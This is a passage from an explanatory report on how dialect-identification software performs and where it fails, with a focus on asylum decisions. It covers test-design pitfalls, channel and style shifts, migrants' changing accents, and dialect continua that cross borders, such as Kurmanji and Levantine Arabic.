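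The last few experiments in the table used voice conversion to add copies of the training clips in other voices, so that the voice would no longer predict the dialect. Adding four voices improved results slightly in Finnish and worsened them slightly in Norwegian, while adding one voice did the reverse. Kuparinen calls the lack of improvement surprising and says Abdullah and colleagues (2025) reported consistent gains from the same technique on Arabic, with both familiar and new kinds of recording. But the Arabic task had only five labels, and the Nordic recordings were older and probably less even in quality. Whether voice conversion helps seems to depend on the data, so a developer who uses it still has to show that the finished classifier works on new speakers.

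The 33.4% is uncertain. Kuparinen gives a 95% confidence interval of 31.8% to 34.9%, but an interval that narrow can only come from treating thousands of clips as independent. The test set was a tenth of 99 interviews, or about ten people for eight dialects, so most dialects had one test speaker each. Kuparinen acknowledges that the choice of interviews strongly affects the scores and that limited computing resources allowed only one division of the data. The large fall in both languages is convincing, but testing on ten other Finns could easily have produced 25% or 45%.

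### Classifying silence

A recording also carries traces of its channel, meaning the room, microphone, phone line and file compression. A classifier can sort recordings by those traces, as a program did in the experiment with one second of silence.

In *Assessing the efficacy of benchmarks for automatic speech accent recognition*, Bock and Shamir used VoxForge, a collection of sentences that volunteers read aloud on their own computers. They kept only the first second of each recording, before the person began to speak, and used eight of these clips per accent. They trained a program on seven and tested it on the eighth. It labeled every test clip correctly over 20 rounds with different random choices, which was better than earlier systems had done using recordings that included the speech.

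The experiment was very small. Bock and Shamir write that they took one clip per person, yet they count only three South Africans in the collection, too few to supply eight clips. Some clips probably came from the same person, and a program can recognise a person's equipment from silence alone. In a further test, the program matched silent clips to 36 individual Americans with about 82% accuracy, where guessing would give under 3%. So speaker leakage may have contributed to the perfect score. On a second collection, the Speech Accent Archive, the program got 28% with five accents, against 20% for guessing. With only four or five clips per accent, that difference could be luck.

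The same problem had already turned up in Arabic. In *Arabic dialect identification*, Bořil, Sangwan and Hansen (2012) investigated why recent systems had done so well on a widely used set of telephone conversations. They found that the recordings of different dialects had different channel and noise characteristics, and that stretches without speech were enough to identify the dialect fairly well.

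Using a larger network does not by itself remove information unrelated to dialect. In *What does an end-to-end dialect identification model learn about non-dialectal information?*, Chowdhury, Ali and colleagues (2020) examined a neural network for Arabic dialects layer by layer. They could recover the speaker's sex and the channel throughout the network, although little of the speaker's identity remained.

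*On the Robustness of Arabic Speech Dialect Identification* describes a network trained on YouTube clips from 17 countries. When tested on dialect speech from broadcast news, sorted into four broad regions, it had a macro F1 of 80%. The researchers then trained a version with an extra label for Modern Standard Arabic, taking most of the examples for that label from television. Its macro F1 on the same broadcast dialect speech was 37%, probably because it had learned to treat the sound of a television broadcast as a sign of the standard language. This is worrying for a tribunal because an ordinary test would not have revealed the fault. The second version still scored 89% on development data resembling its training data.

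An auditor can easily repeat the silence test by running the finished classifier on the pauses in its test recordings, where it should do no better than guessing. Passing is only partly reassuring, because a microphone also changes how the speech itself sounds, and removing the pauses does not remove that effect. Testing on recordings made with different equipment from the training recordings is a stronger check.

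### Reading aloud and talking freely

People usually speak more carefully when they read aloud than when they chat, and many speech collections consist largely of reading because it is cheap to record. In *Do Speech Representations Preserve Regional Accent Across Read and Spontaneous Speech?*, Perez-Toro, Arias-Vergara and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the speaking style changes. They used recordings of 500 people from nine German-speaking regions, including parts of Austria, Switzerland and northern Italy. Everyone read out numbers, commands and sentences, and all but two also talked freely, imagining a listener from their home region.

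The team compared ten ways of summarising a speaker's recordings as numbers, most of them embeddings from pretrained networks. For each, they trained small classifiers on 70% of the speakers and tested them on the rest, repeating this for five different splits. On read speech, embeddings from Whisper did best, with a UAR of 48.9% for the nine regions. When the team merged the regions into three (roughly north, middle and south), UAR rose to 76.7%. Both results are well above chance, and above the 35.3% and 56.0% that Dobbriner and colleagues reached in 2019 with older methods and a different split of the data. Training and testing on free speech gave similar results, 43.1% and 75.6%.

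The classifiers did poorly when the team trained them on one speaking style and tested them on the other. A classifier trained on read speech and tested on free speech had a nine-region UAR of 11%, the same as guessing. One trained on free speech and tested on read speech had a UAR of 18%.

Predicted locations also became less accurate when the style of speech changed. With read speech in both training and testing, the median error was 148 kilometres, compared with 242 for always answering with the average location. After the change of style, the classifier's median error rose to 363 kilometres, worse than always giving the average location.

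The two tasks differed in vocabulary and in how local the speech was, as well as in style, because someone who imagines talking to a neighbour will probably use more dialect than someone reading a list of numbers. Real cases combine these changes too. An applicant talking to an official from another country may use less dialect than at home, and a classifier trained on relaxed conversation could then fail as badly as one trained on reading.

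The embeddings that did best in the ordinary test were among the worst after the switch. ECAPA-TDNN, which engineers train to tell speakers apart, began with a UAR of only about 24% on the nine regions but lost almost nothing. Perez-Toro and colleagues suspect that an embedding keeps its regional information if it changes little when the same person goes from reading to talking. The pattern across their ten methods fits that idea, but they call it exploratory, and it weakens considerably without the two speaker-recognition networks. Still, the system that scores highest on matched recordings can do poorly on a different kind of speech.

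They also ran several controls on the read speech:

| Control | Nine regions | Three regions |
|---|---|---|
| Test sentences also used in training | about 48% | 77% |
| Test sentences not used in training | 40% | 73% |
| Same microphone in training and test | 36% | 68% |
| Different microphones | 27% | 60% |

Familiar sentences and familiar microphones therefore both raised the scores, though neither explains all of the regional information. The microphone comparison was a separate experiment, so its scores start from a lower level. Matching the amount of speech did not change the drop in scores between speaking styles. A classifier given only each speaker's age and sex had a UAR of 14%, so the regional results did not come from differences in age and sex between regions, such as a surplus of young men in Bavaria.

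### Recordings from a new source

Changes in style and microphone are examples of domain shift, a difference between the recordings a classifier is trained on and those it is later used on. Moving a classifier from YouTube to phone calls changes several things at once, including the topics and how people speak to each other.

NADI, the Arabic contest whose 2025 winning system chose among eight countries, made this its main test in 2026. The organisers collected new speech from 18 cities in six countries (Sullivan, Talafha and colleagues, 2026, *NADI 2026*). They told the teams only that the countries were among the 20 labels of ADI-20, the large collection on which the organisers had trained their own baseline system. A team that knew the six countries could have made its system ignore the other labels, which would have raised its score without making it better at telling dialects apart.

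The baseline correctly labelled 81.19% of recordings that resembled its training data, but only 28.70% of the new ones. Guessing among 20 labels would give 5%, so the baseline still did better than chance. Part of the drop may come from harder dialects rather than unfamiliar recordings, because the two test sets contained different mixes of countries. In July 2026, the most accurate entry in the contest, which was open to specialists, named the correct country for 56.15% of the new recordings.

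That entry, from the Saudi company Thakaa, combined sound with automatic transcripts, giving the transcripts 30% of the weight. Three of the top five systems mixed text and sound. Another team, Salesteq, came first on the contest's other measure, an average cost that counts missed and false identifications separately. A vendor that can choose among several measures can therefore often find one on which its product leads.

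Sullivan and colleagues wonder whether they made the task too hard. They would prefer future contests to reveal which dialects are covered and to test several distinct kinds of recording, which would help show which kinds are hard to classify. But the harder task is closer to the real situation of someone deciding whether to trust a classifier on unfamiliar recordings.

Scores can fall even further. The network in *On the Robustness of Arabic Speech Dialect Identification* had a macro F1 of 92% on YouTube clips like its training data, but less than 1% on television dramas from seven countries. Giving every clip the same one of those seven labels would score about 4%, so the network must have been making a systematic mistake, perhaps assigning most clips to countries that were not in the test.

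The researchers then used an earlier version of the network to label thousands of hours of new YouTube videos and trained on the result. This raised the score on the dramas to between 39% and 45%. It made little difference whether they used the network's highest-confidence labels, its lowest-confidence labels or the country in the video's search terms. The variety of the new recordings may have mattered more than whether their labels were correct.

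### Regions with few speakers

Overall accuracy can hide large differences between groups. In the German study, overall accuracy was 57%, but recall (the share of cases from a region that were classified correctly) was 65% for Bavarian, with 100 speakers, and 10% for South Franconian, with 13. Regions with more speakers tended to have higher recall, with a rank correlation of 0.87 across the nine regions, where 1 would be a perfect match.

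Perez-Toro and colleagues warn against concluding that South Franconian is hard to recognise. The training data contained very few examples of it, and each test included only about four South Franconians, so the 10% figure is very rough.

Equal numbers of speakers per accent reduce the problem but do not remove it. *Human and computer recognition of regional accents and ethnic groups from British English speech* (Hanani, Russell and Carey, 2013) tested several systems on 14 British and Irish accents, with about 20 speakers for each. One of the simpler systems correctly labelled 17 of 18 speakers from the Scottish Highlands but only seven of 18 from Birmingham. It assigned the other 11 Birmingham speakers to seven different accents. Some accents are more like their neighbours than others, and speech varies more within some towns.

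This matters especially for asylum cases, because the countries people flee, such as Yemen and Somalia, are often ones with few recordings or none.

### Comparing errors in kilometres

The 148 kilometres for German is not comparable with the 146 kilometres that Bharadwaj and colleagues obtained for northern India in PRiSM, their test of software that writes speech as phone symbols. The German figure is a median and the Indian one is a mean. The Indian speakers were also spread over a much larger area, so an error of that size is a greater achievement there. But the Indian test reused postcodes from the training data, whereas a German test speaker could come from a town with no training speakers.

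Bharadwaj and colleagues also counted how often a system's first choice was the correct location. Of the systems that used phone symbols, the best was right 45.7% of the time, compared with 3.3% for always choosing the most common location. A system can be within 150 kilometres on average and still name the wrong place more than half the time.

They also tested two general-purpose AI models from 2025 without training them on the task. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 6.5% of the time, and about 65% of its answers fell in three or four spots near New Delhi. Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni placed nearly everyone in New Delhi and was right 5.3% of the time. Both models are now old, so these results are little guide to how current ones perform. This clustering is worth checking for in any system, because answers near a capital can have a tolerable average distance error while carrying almost no information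 about the speaker.

### How well people do

A classifier's error rate is easier to judge when compared with how well people do on the same recordings. Hanani and colleagues played recordings of the 14 accents to 24 native British listeners aged 21 to 78, none of whom had studied phonetics. Each listener heard 30 to 40 seconds of each of 20 people reading the same short passage, and chose each person's accent from the list. They were right 58% of the time, compared with 7% for guessing.

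Listeners were much more accurate with accents they knew. They identified 76% of speakers from places where they had lived and 52% of speakers from elsewhere. They identified only 40% of speakers whose accents they had described beforehand as unfamiliar. When they were wrong, they mostly chose a nearby region. They placed speakers from Denbigh in Liverpool slightly more often than in North Wales, where Denbigh is, and they confused Glasgow with the Highlands and Dublin with Belfast.

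The software did much better. A system adapted from language identification got 89.6% right, and a version of ACCDIST, which compares a speaker's vowels with one another, got 95.2%. No test speaker appeared in the training data.

The comparison nevertheless favoured the software. It had trained on a dozen or so people from each place reading the same passage used in the test, while the listeners had only what they had picked up in everyday life. The researchers had recorded each regional accent in its own town, so the rooms' acoustics may have given the software extra clues. ACCDIST is less vulnerable to this because it uses the distances between a speaker's vowels, which change little when a room affects all the vowels alike. All the regional speakers had lived in one place since birth, and people with mixed histories would have been harder for both the software and the listeners to place.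 The listeners were ordinary members of the public, so their 58% is a fair standard for an official who thinks an applicant "doesn't sound Syrian", but it does not measure what a trained dialectologist like Stanley Ellis could do.

### What a credible test report contains

If a vendor states that its software recognises Levantine Arabic with 90% accuracy, a reader relying on that figure should first find out how many speakers were tested. If the software got nine out of ten Levantine speakers right, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 55% and almost 100%. With 90 right out of 100, the range narrows to roughly 82% to 95%. The vendor should calculate margins of error from the number of speakers, because even ten thousand clips from ten people sample only ten speakers. It should also state that no speaker appears in both the training and test data. Where the speakers are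 unknown, as with YouTube, the best substitute is to put all the clips from a channel in the same set.

Anyone reporting test results has to explain where the test labels came from and who checked them. In the Arabic robustness study, a native speaker listened to 100 clips for which the network's prediction differed from the video's country label. The label was wrong for about three-quarters of the clips, and the network had the right dialect for only about one in nine of those. The label error rate for the whole collection would be lower, because the speaker checked only clips where the prediction and label differed. To test inferences about where people grew up, the labels should come from the speakers' residence histories.

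A test report should include the full table of true labels against given labels, with the number of speakers in each cell, as well as the overall percentage and its margin of error. Readers can use the table to work out the recall for every group and how often the software gives that group's label to people from a neighbouring region. Recall alone doesn't show these errors. For example, a program could recognise 90% of Levantine speakers and still label half of all Egyptians Levantine. The report should compare these figures with those of a program that guesses or always gives the most common answer. It should also give the number of recordings the developers left out because they were short, noisy or inconclusive, since leaving out difficult cases is an easy way to raise a score.

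The most important test is one under the conditions of use. An asylum office should test the software on people from the countries its applicants come from, recorded over its own phone lines or microphones, in the usual setting and for the usual length of time. The vendor should not have trained or adjusted the software on any of these recordings. Some of the speakers should come from places not on the software's list, because some real applicants will, and the test report should show which labels the software gave them. The test report should also include results for silent stretches and for equipment absent from the training data.

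Finally, the report must name the exact version the vendor tested. An update can make an earlier test useless, as happened when Tseng and colleagues first added a sixth label to their English accent classifier.

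## Speakers who have moved or learned a second variety

The regional speakers in Hanani and colleagues' British test had all lived in one place since birth, so each recording had one clearly correct label. Asylum seekers have by definition moved, and many have spent years in other countries on the way. Second dialect acquisition is the learning of features from another variety of one's own language, usually after moving. Newcomers can usually make themselves understood from the first day, so they have less reason than learners of a foreign language to master the new variety fully. Most people change some features and keep others, and a fixed list of labels doesn't include the resulting mixture.

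### Which features change first

*Dialect Acquisition* (Chambers, 1992) reports on six Canadian youngsters from two families who had moved to southern England in 1983 and 1984. From their speech and several other studies, Chambers proposed eight principles of how newcomers adapt. Newcomers pick up new words before new pronunciations, so a Canadian child will say "lorry" while still sounding Canadian. They also learn simple sound rules before complex ones, and drop an old rule sooner than they learn a new one.

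One rule the Canadians had to drop makes "putting" sound like "pudding". A child can drop it without learning individual words, because pronouncing a clear t wherever the spelling has one will rarely sound wrong. The southern English vowel of "bath" is harder for a northerner to learn, because southerners use a long vowel in "grass" and "plant" but a short one in "gas" and "ant", and the learner has to memorise which words take which. A southerner moving north can use the short vowel in all four words.

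Speakers take time to learn even a simple rule of a new accent. Tagliamonte and Molfenter (2007), in *How'd you get that accent?*, followed three children for six years as they changed from the Canadian t to the British one. All three eventually sounded local. They gradually used the British pronunciation more, and they learned in which contexts English speakers favour it before they used it as often as English speakers do. A recording from the middle of those six years would have contained both pronunciations, making it hard to place the children in either country.

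People who start late may never master irregular patterns such as the Philadelphia vowels of "mad" and "sad". The linguist Arvilla Payne studied children whose families had moved from other states to King of Prussia, a suburb of the city. They picked up most of the local features, and those who arrived younger picked up more, but they generally failed to master that pattern. Age alone doesn't explain the failure, since children born into the pattern learn it very early. *Learning to talk Philadelphian* (Roberts and Labov, 1995) found that 18 Philadelphia children aged three and four had mostly acquired it. Children probably learn it from their parents, before they have schoolmates to copy.

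Such patterns are therefore unusually good evidence of where a speaker spent early childhood. A speaker who gets all the Philadelphia words right very probably heard them at home as a toddler. Getting them wrong is weaker evidence that a speaker grew up elsewhere, because someone born in Philadelphia to parents from Ohio may also get them wrong.

How completely a newcomer's accent changes depends heavily on age at arrival. Cole and Jeffries (2026), in *Accent Change without Face-to-Face Interaction among University Students during Covid-19*, describe an accent as relatively fixed by about 12 or 13. They also report the linguist Peter Trudgill's hypothesis that children under eight can fully acquire a second dialect, that doing so becomes harder between eight and 14, and that it is very unlikely after that. These ages are all approximate.

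### Adults who move

Adults rarely replace one accent with another, but many people's accents change noticeably. In a 1999 study that Cole and Jeffries summarise, Munro, Derwing and Flege recorded ten Canadians who had moved to Alabama as adults. Listeners from Canada and Alabama judged their accents to be between Canadian and Alabamian. The researchers analysed the recordings by ear and confirmed that the ten had adopted southern vowels, consonants, melody and rhythm, even though many Americans look down on southern speech.

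A classifier limited to "Canada" and "Alabama" would probably split its score between them, which would at least hint at the truth. With a longer list, it might instead pick Ohio or Kentucky, whose accents share features with both, even though the speaker had never lived in either state.

Time spent in a place is a poor guide to how far someone's accent has changed. Most Canadians pronounce "cot" and "caught" alike, while New Yorkers pronounce them differently. *Linguistic and Social Factors Favoring Acquisition of Contrast in a New Dialect* found that Canadians living in New York had developed a small but measurable difference between the two vowels. Whether they had married a New Yorker was the strongest social influence on the size of that difference, and total years in the city mattered less. Officials can check how long someone lived in a place more easily than whom they talked to there.

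People also shift towards accents that aren't local to the place they moved to. Evans and Iverson (2007) tested students from the north of England before university, three months after they started, and at the end of their first and second years. The students' vowels in words like "cup" and "bath" became slightly more southern. They attended universities in different parts of the country, so they can't all have been copying the locals. Cole and Jeffries attribute the shift at least partly to the prestige of standard southern English. A classifier might take such a student for someone from farther south, but the change would be little help in working out where the student had studied.

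Speakers may pick up features of another region's accent without moving there. Stuart-Smith and colleagues found that people in Glasgow who were strongly engaged with *EastEnders*, a television soap set in London, used two London features more often, including saying "fink" for "think". Trudgill disputes that television caused this and holds that accents change only through people talking to each other. The correlation doesn't settle whether television was the cause, but it is enough to make a single London consonant weak evidence that a speaker grew up in London.

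*Patterns of dialect accommodation to phonology and morphology among Sudanese residents* describes Sudanese immigrants in Cairo who freely adopted Cairene Arabic word forms, such as prefixes and endings, but changed their sounds only a little. Many researchers had expected the reverse. A classifier that works from sound might still label these speakers Sudanese while one that works from transcripts labels them Egyptian, even if both work correctly.

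Migrants also have different reasons to change how they speak. Fakhouri (2025), in *The Influence Of Age, Sex, And Length Of Stay*, starts from the observation that Syrians in Jordan need the local dialect to communicate effectively. Miller, in *Between accomodation and resistance*, writes about people who moved to Cairo from Upper Egypt, the country's poorer south. The region's reputation for poverty and traditionalism affects how they and the Cairenes get on, which can push a migrant either to hide a southern accent or to keep it. It also seems to matter whether the changing language is the speaker's first. *L2 speakers are more flexible than L1 speakers in second dialect acquisition* (2025) compares the two groups and states its finding in the title. If that holds for Arabic, a Kurd from Aleppo who learned Arabic at school may lose more of the Aleppo accent than an Arab neighbour who made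 the same move.

### The Queen and Alistair Cooke

A speaker's accent can change even if they never move. In *Monophthongal vowel changes in Received Pronunciation*, Harrington, Palethorpe and Watson measured the vowels in nine of Queen Elizabeth II's Christmas broadcasts from the 1950s, the years around 1970, and the 1980s. Between the 1950s and the 1980s, 10 of her 11 vowels shifted significantly in at least one of their two main resonances. On average, they moved about halfway toward the vowels of female BBC broadcasters in the 1980s. The Queen had followed a change in the speech around her, presumably without meaning to.

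Part of such a shift can come from an ageing voice. In *The Influence of Age on Estimating Sound Change Acoustically From Longitudinal Data*, Reubold and Harrington found that the lower of the two resonances fell in many of the Queen's vowels between the ages of 26 and 76, along with the pitch of her voice. This resonance did not fall in the same way for Dagmar Berghoff, a German newsreader tracked from 33 to 70, so nobody can apply a standard correction for age.

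Accents can keep changing in adulthood, as the Queen's vowels did, so a speaker who leaves home may miss later changes there. A classifier trained on recent videos from Aleppo, for example, compares a man who left in 2012 with people whose accents may have changed since he left.

Reubold and Harrington also studied a man whose accent changed and later changed back. Alistair Cooke grew up in Lancashire, emigrated to the United States as a young man and broadcast *Letter from America* on the BBC until 2004, when he was 95. According to an anecdote, he had swapped his northern accent for Received Pronunciation, the prestige accent of southern England, at the age of 12 or 13. In a recording from 1934, when he was 25, he used the long southern vowel in words like "bath", which supports the anecdote.

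To follow that vowel over his life, they measured its distance from two of his other vowels, roughly those of "cat" and "father", and took the logarithm of the ratio:

d = log(distance from "cat" / distance from "father")

A negative d means that the vowel in Cooke's "bath" was closer to the one in "cat", as it is for most Americans, and a positive d means that it was closer to the one in "father". Like ACCDIST, this measure compares the speaker's vowels with each other, which should cancel most of the effect of ageing. By ear, Cooke's "bath" words were consistently American in the broadcasts from 1951 to 1975. Many were in between during the next two years, and from 1977, when he was nearly 70 and still broadcasting from America, they were southern English again.

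A classifier that relied on the vowel in "bath" would have placed Cooke in southern England at 25, in America at 51 and in southern England again at 84. But "bath" has the vowel of "cat" in Lancashire as well as in America, so a program with only British labels might have got his origin right in the 1960s by matching his American vowel to the Lancashire one.

### Accommodation, standard speech and imitation

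Some accent changes last only about as long as a conversation. Most people drift towards the speech of the person they are talking to, which linguists call accommodation. Cole and Jeffries cite an experiment by Babel (2010) in which New Zealanders shifted towards an Australian's pronunciation, and those with a more favourable unconscious attitude to Australia shifted further. Repeated accommodation may turn into lasting change. Pardo and colleagues (2012) followed five pairs of male room-mates at an American college for a year, and listeners judged that four of the pairs had come to sound more alike. Room-mates who said they were closer to each other sounded more alike.

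In an asylum interview, the interpreter may come from a different country than the speaker. An Iraqi who has spent an hour adjusting his speech to a Lebanese interpreter could get a higher Levantine score than he would talking to his sister. A longer recording doesn't solve this, because he is still talking to the same interpreter. Two recordings with different listeners would show how much he adjusts.

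Not every unwelcome result should be explained away like this, though. In a doctoral thesis on how speakers of different Arabic dialects understand one another, Soliman found that they rely mostly on their own dialects when they talk to each other, and borrow less from Modern Standard Arabic than earlier studies had reported.

Switching to a standard variety, as many of the Gulf speakers on Al Jazeera apparently did, is a larger and more deliberate step. An applicant who regards an interview with a government office as a formal occasion may switch too. If the standard language is one of the classifier's labels, the classifier may well rank it first, which is correct but doesn't indicate where the speaker grew up. Otherwise, it has to pick a country from whatever regional traces remain, or favour the country whose training recordings contained the most formal speech.

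Deliberate imitation is easier to start than to keep up. German et al. (2013), in *Reassignment of consonant allophones in rapid dialect acquisition*, taught speakers to replace their r with a flap, a quick tap of the tongue. All of them managed it at least some of the time and could still do it a week later. Imitating a whole accent takes much more than changing one consonant. An imitator will probably get the well-known substitutions right but make mistakes on irregular words, for the same reason that newcomers do.

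An expert can look for slips in an imitated accent. A classifier has no label for imitation, so if the imitated features outweigh the others, it will output the imitated place, possibly with a high score. Training data can make this worse, since some Arabic collections include actors performing a dialect in television dramas. People may also imitate an accent without meaning to deceive the authorities. For example, a refugee who spent years hiding an accent from hostile neighbours may find it hard to stop.

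### Growing up with two varieties

Most children of migrants end up sounding like their friends, so a classifier will usually give them the local label, which correctly identifies where they grew up. They may still keep traces of their parents' variety. *Partial Mergers and Near-Distinctions* examined such children and adults who had moved between American dialect areas. Both groups sounded closer to the dialect of the second community when they talked freely than when they read word lists aloud.

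Having the person read a word list as well as talk may therefore be an easy way to look for an older accent. This should work less well in Arabic, because speakers tend to read aloud in the standard language.

Two varieties can also be spoken in the same place. Shetewi (2018), in *Acquisition of Sociolinguistic Variation in a Dialect Contact Situation*, recorded 40 children and adolescents, aged 3 to 17, in a Bedouin-speaking community of Palestinian refugees just outside Damascus. They were growing up hearing both Bedouin and urban pronunciations. Bedouin varieties typically pronounce the word for "heart" with a g, as *galb*, which is also common in Iraq and the Gulf. A classifier trained mainly on urban Syrian speech could label one of these children Iraqi, although the child had always lived just outside Damascus.

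### Aleppo, Cairo, Istanbul

Karim, an invented example, was born in Aleppo and moved to Cairo with his parents at seven. He went to school there until he was 19 and then moved to Istanbul, where he has lived for 15 years.

Karim had learned the speech of Aleppo by the age of seven, including a habit of turning the long a of certain words into a long e, as in *lsēn* for "tongue", where the written language has *lisān*. He arrived in Cairo just under Trudgill's limit of eight and spent 12 years with Egyptian classmates, so at 19 he probably passed for a Cairene with most people. He said *gamal* for "camel", with the Cairo g, and *dilwa'ti* for "now". He also said *'alb* for "heart", but people in both cities say it that way, so it doesn't help to place him. At home he still heard Aleppo speech from his parents. He now shares a flat in Istanbul with other Syrians, says *halla'* instead of *dilwa'ti*,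 and calls his identity card a *kimlik*, the Turkish word.

A system with broad dialect labels, such as Voxlect, might label one of his clips Egyptian and the next Levantine. The system that won the 2025 NADI contest has no label for Syria, so it would have to output Egypt, or perhaps Jordan or Palestine when he sounds more Levantine. A system that predicts a single point could place him halfway between Aleppo and Cairo, in the Mediterranean. No Arab country on any list would explain his use of the word *kimlik*, although a human listener would find it one of the more informative words in the recording.

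Suppose Karim says he comes from Aleppo, and the software returns 80% Egyptian. Whether that counts against him depends on the rest of his story. A largely Egyptian result should be expected if he has described his school years in Cairo, but it would be a serious problem for his account if he had said he lived in Aleppo until he was 20. An official who enters only Syria as the claimed origin cannot tell these cases apart.

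People like Karim may be especially common among those whose speech the authorities test. Germany's asylum office runs dialect software on applicants whose documents are missing or doubtful. In Verfassungsblog's *Where Are You Really From?* (2026), Juliane Beck argues that such software can hardly assess people whose speech has changed over a long migration. She adds that the office will not easily identify these people beforehand, since it would not need the software if their dialect were clear from the start.

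### Why the recordings leave movers out

Dialect researchers have traditionally deliberately avoided people like Karim. Stanley Ellis recorded rural England for a survey of elderly people with deep roots in their villages. Dialectologists call their favourite informants NORMs, for non-mobile older rural males. This preference makes sense for mapping a village's traditional speech, since including a woman who had spent 20 years in London would make the map less accurate.

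If a classifier is tested only on speakers who have stayed in one place, its measured error rate applies only to such speakers. However accurate that measurement is, it puts no limit on how often the classifier is wrong about people who have moved. Testing more settled speakers narrows the margin of error for settled speakers but provides no information about the error rate for people who have moved.

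Collections of YouTube speech include speakers who have moved, but nobody has marked which ones. A Syrian who grew up in Cairo and appears on a Syrian channel is labelled "Syria". If the program outputs "Egypt", that counts as a mistake, though it may have correctly identified where he grew up. The average score does not separate these cases from other errors.

Sprekend Nederland, the Dutch project that van Leeuwen and Orr describe, partly closed the gap. Its app asked people about their schools, whether they had always lived in the same place, and how long ago they had moved to their current one. Two months after the launch, it had about 5,000 participants. With answers like these, an engineer can report results separately for people who stayed, people who moved before the age of eight, and people who moved as adults. A vendor could collect the same information with a one-page questionnaire.

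### Predicting a history instead of a place

Van Leeuwen and Orr proposed changing the question as well as the data. They point out that people already describe accents as histories. One might say of a woman that she sounds like a German who has lived in New York for years, and a forensic examiner may report traces of several regional accents in one voice. In their most general version, the software would calculate

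p(x(t) | s)

meaning the likely places x at each age t, given the speech s. The answer for Karim would be a series of maps, with Aleppo bright in the early ones, then Cairo, then Istanbul. They call this "quite a phenomenal task". One obstacle is that features don't come with dates. Much the same mixture could come from a childhood in Aleppo followed by Cairo or from the reverse, and only details such as the vowel of *lsēn* would help to put the two in order.

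A more modest version gives up on the order and predicts how much each region contributed. To score it, van Leeuwen and Orr suggest cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities matches another:

H = −Σ p_ref(i) · log p_hyp(i)

Here p_ref(i) is the true share of region i, p_hyp(i) is the predicted share, and a lower score is better. Suppose, ignoring Istanbul for now, that Karim's accent is 60% Egyptian and 40% Levantine. Program A predicts 98% Egyptian and 2% Levantine, while program B predicts 60% and 40%.

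| Scoring | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| True label: Egyptian only | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| True label: 60% Egyptian, 40% Levantine | 1.58 | 0.67 |

A looks far better when each person's label names only one place, but B does better when the label can include two. The lowest possible score for this speaker is then 0.67. Engineers usually train classifiers with one place per person, which rewards a program for being confident about people like Karim when it should be less certain.

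Including Istanbul again reveals a weakness in the measure. If Istanbul counts for 5% of Karim's origin and a program gives Turkey a probability of zero, perhaps because Turkey isn't on its list, the logarithm of zero makes the error infinite. Van Leeuwen and Orr note that the error can grow without limit in this way.

A deeper difficulty is how to calculate the 60% and 40%. Van Leeuwen and Orr described the task in 2016 but did not build a system to carry it out. Their formula requires a weight for each age and another for how strongly each place's accent influences people. They specify neither, and the Canadians in New York suggest that marriage can matter more than where someone lives or for how many years. Without agreed weights, the "true" shares are partly guesswork. Even so, a list of the places where someone lived, and at what ages, would be a better label than a single country, and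 it requires no weights.

One argument for using ordinary classifiers anyway is that a speaker's childhood accent usually remains detectable. Cole and Jeffries, citing Clopper and Pisoni, say that it is often possible to tell broadly where people spent their childhood even if they moved as adults. Much of the other evidence supports this. The Canadians in Alabama still sounded partly Canadian, the Sudanese in Cairo kept most of their original sounds, and Cooke returned to the vowel of his youth after decades without it.

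The reply works for people who moved as adults, provided that someone looks for the surviving features. A dialectologist can give one vowel more weight than 20 borrowed words, but training on settled speakers doesn't teach a classifier which features outlast a move. The reply is much weaker for people who moved as children. Cooke's "bath" returned to the accent he had probably learned at 12 or 13, not to a Lancashire one. Karim left Aleppo at seven, so it would be unremarkable if a recording of him had no trace of the city. The same result would be hard to explain if the recording were of a brother who had left at 20.

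## From a dialect to a nationality or ethnic group

A classifier can correctly label the dialect of someone who has never moved and still give the wrong country, because many communities that share a dialect are older than the borders that now divide them.

### Dialects that cross borders

Speech usually differs only a little between neighbouring villages, perhaps in a vowel or a word. People in each village can understand those in the next, but people from opposite ends of a long chain of villages might not understand each other at all. Linguists call this a dialect continuum. An isogloss is the line on a map where one form replaces another. Isoglosses for different features rarely coincide, so most dialects have no clear boundary.

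Many state borders cut across dialect continua. For example, the traditional dialects around Nijmegen in the Netherlands and Cleves in Germany belong to one group. Such dialects can slowly diverge because children on each side of the border learn a different standard language at school.

Kurmanji, the northern form of Kurdish, extends across parts of Turkey, Syria, Iraq and Iran. Matras (2021), in *Revisiting Kurdish dialect geography*, reports a survey of more than 200 Kurdish speakers from over 150 places, who translated the same phrases into their own dialects. In the east, an old long u (written û) has turned into an "ee" sound (written î). The table shows three words in five places, from west to east:

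| Place | "you" (plural) | "was" | "all" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afrin area, Syria | hûn | bû | ḥemû |
| Kobane, Syria | hûn | bû | ḥemû |
| Qamishli, Syria | ûn, win | bû | hemi |
| Derik, Syria | hûn | bî | ḥemî |
| Zakho, Iraq | hîn | bî | hemî |

The change affects none of these words in Kobane, one in Qamishli, two in Derik and all three in Zakho. The Syrian-Iraqi border runs between Derik and Zakho, well east of where the change begins. But Zakho's words for "foot" and "I can" differ from those in all four Syrian places, so an expert with a long enough recording would have a fair chance of telling Derik from Zakho.

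Speakers from Qamishli and the Turkish town of Nusaybin would be harder to tell apart. The towns face each other across the border, and speech in their area shares several recent changes, including *çilo* for "how". An analyst who recognised this local dialect would still not know whether the speaker grew up in Syria or Turkey.

### Comparing 25 Arab cities

Alsudais, Alotaibi and Alomary (2021), in *Similarities between Arabic Dialects*, tested how well Arabic dialects match borders. They used MADAR, a set of 2,000 travel phrases that translators had put into the dialects of 25 cities in 15 countries. For each city they made a list of numbers, one per word. A word got a high number if it was common in that city's sentences but appeared in few other cities'. They then compared the lists of two cities, a and b, by cosine similarity:

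similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top line multiplies the two cities' numbers for each word and adds the results. The bottom line removes the effect of the lists' overall size. The answer is 0 if the cities share no words and 1 if the two lists have the same proportions.

Pairs of cities in the same country had an average similarity of 66.9%, compared with 22.2% for pairs in different countries. But four cross-border pairs scored above 66.9%: Damascus and Amman, Damascus and Salt (a Jordanian city near Amman), Jerusalem and Amman, and Jerusalem and Salt. These four pairs were therefore more alike than some pairs within a single country.

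All four pairs are neighbours, and mistakes about someone's country are most likely between neighbours. Similarity tended to fall with distance, with a correlation of about −0.5 across all 288 pairs. Most of the 288 are far apart, like Rabat and Muscat, and few people would confuse them, so the proportion of four in 288 may understate the risk of such mistakes.

The study compared written words, not accents. Arabic spelling normally omits short vowels and can hide differences between consonants. Many men in Amman say *galb* for "heart" and people in Damascus say *'alb*, but both can spell it the same way. Speech might therefore distinguish the two cities better than text does.

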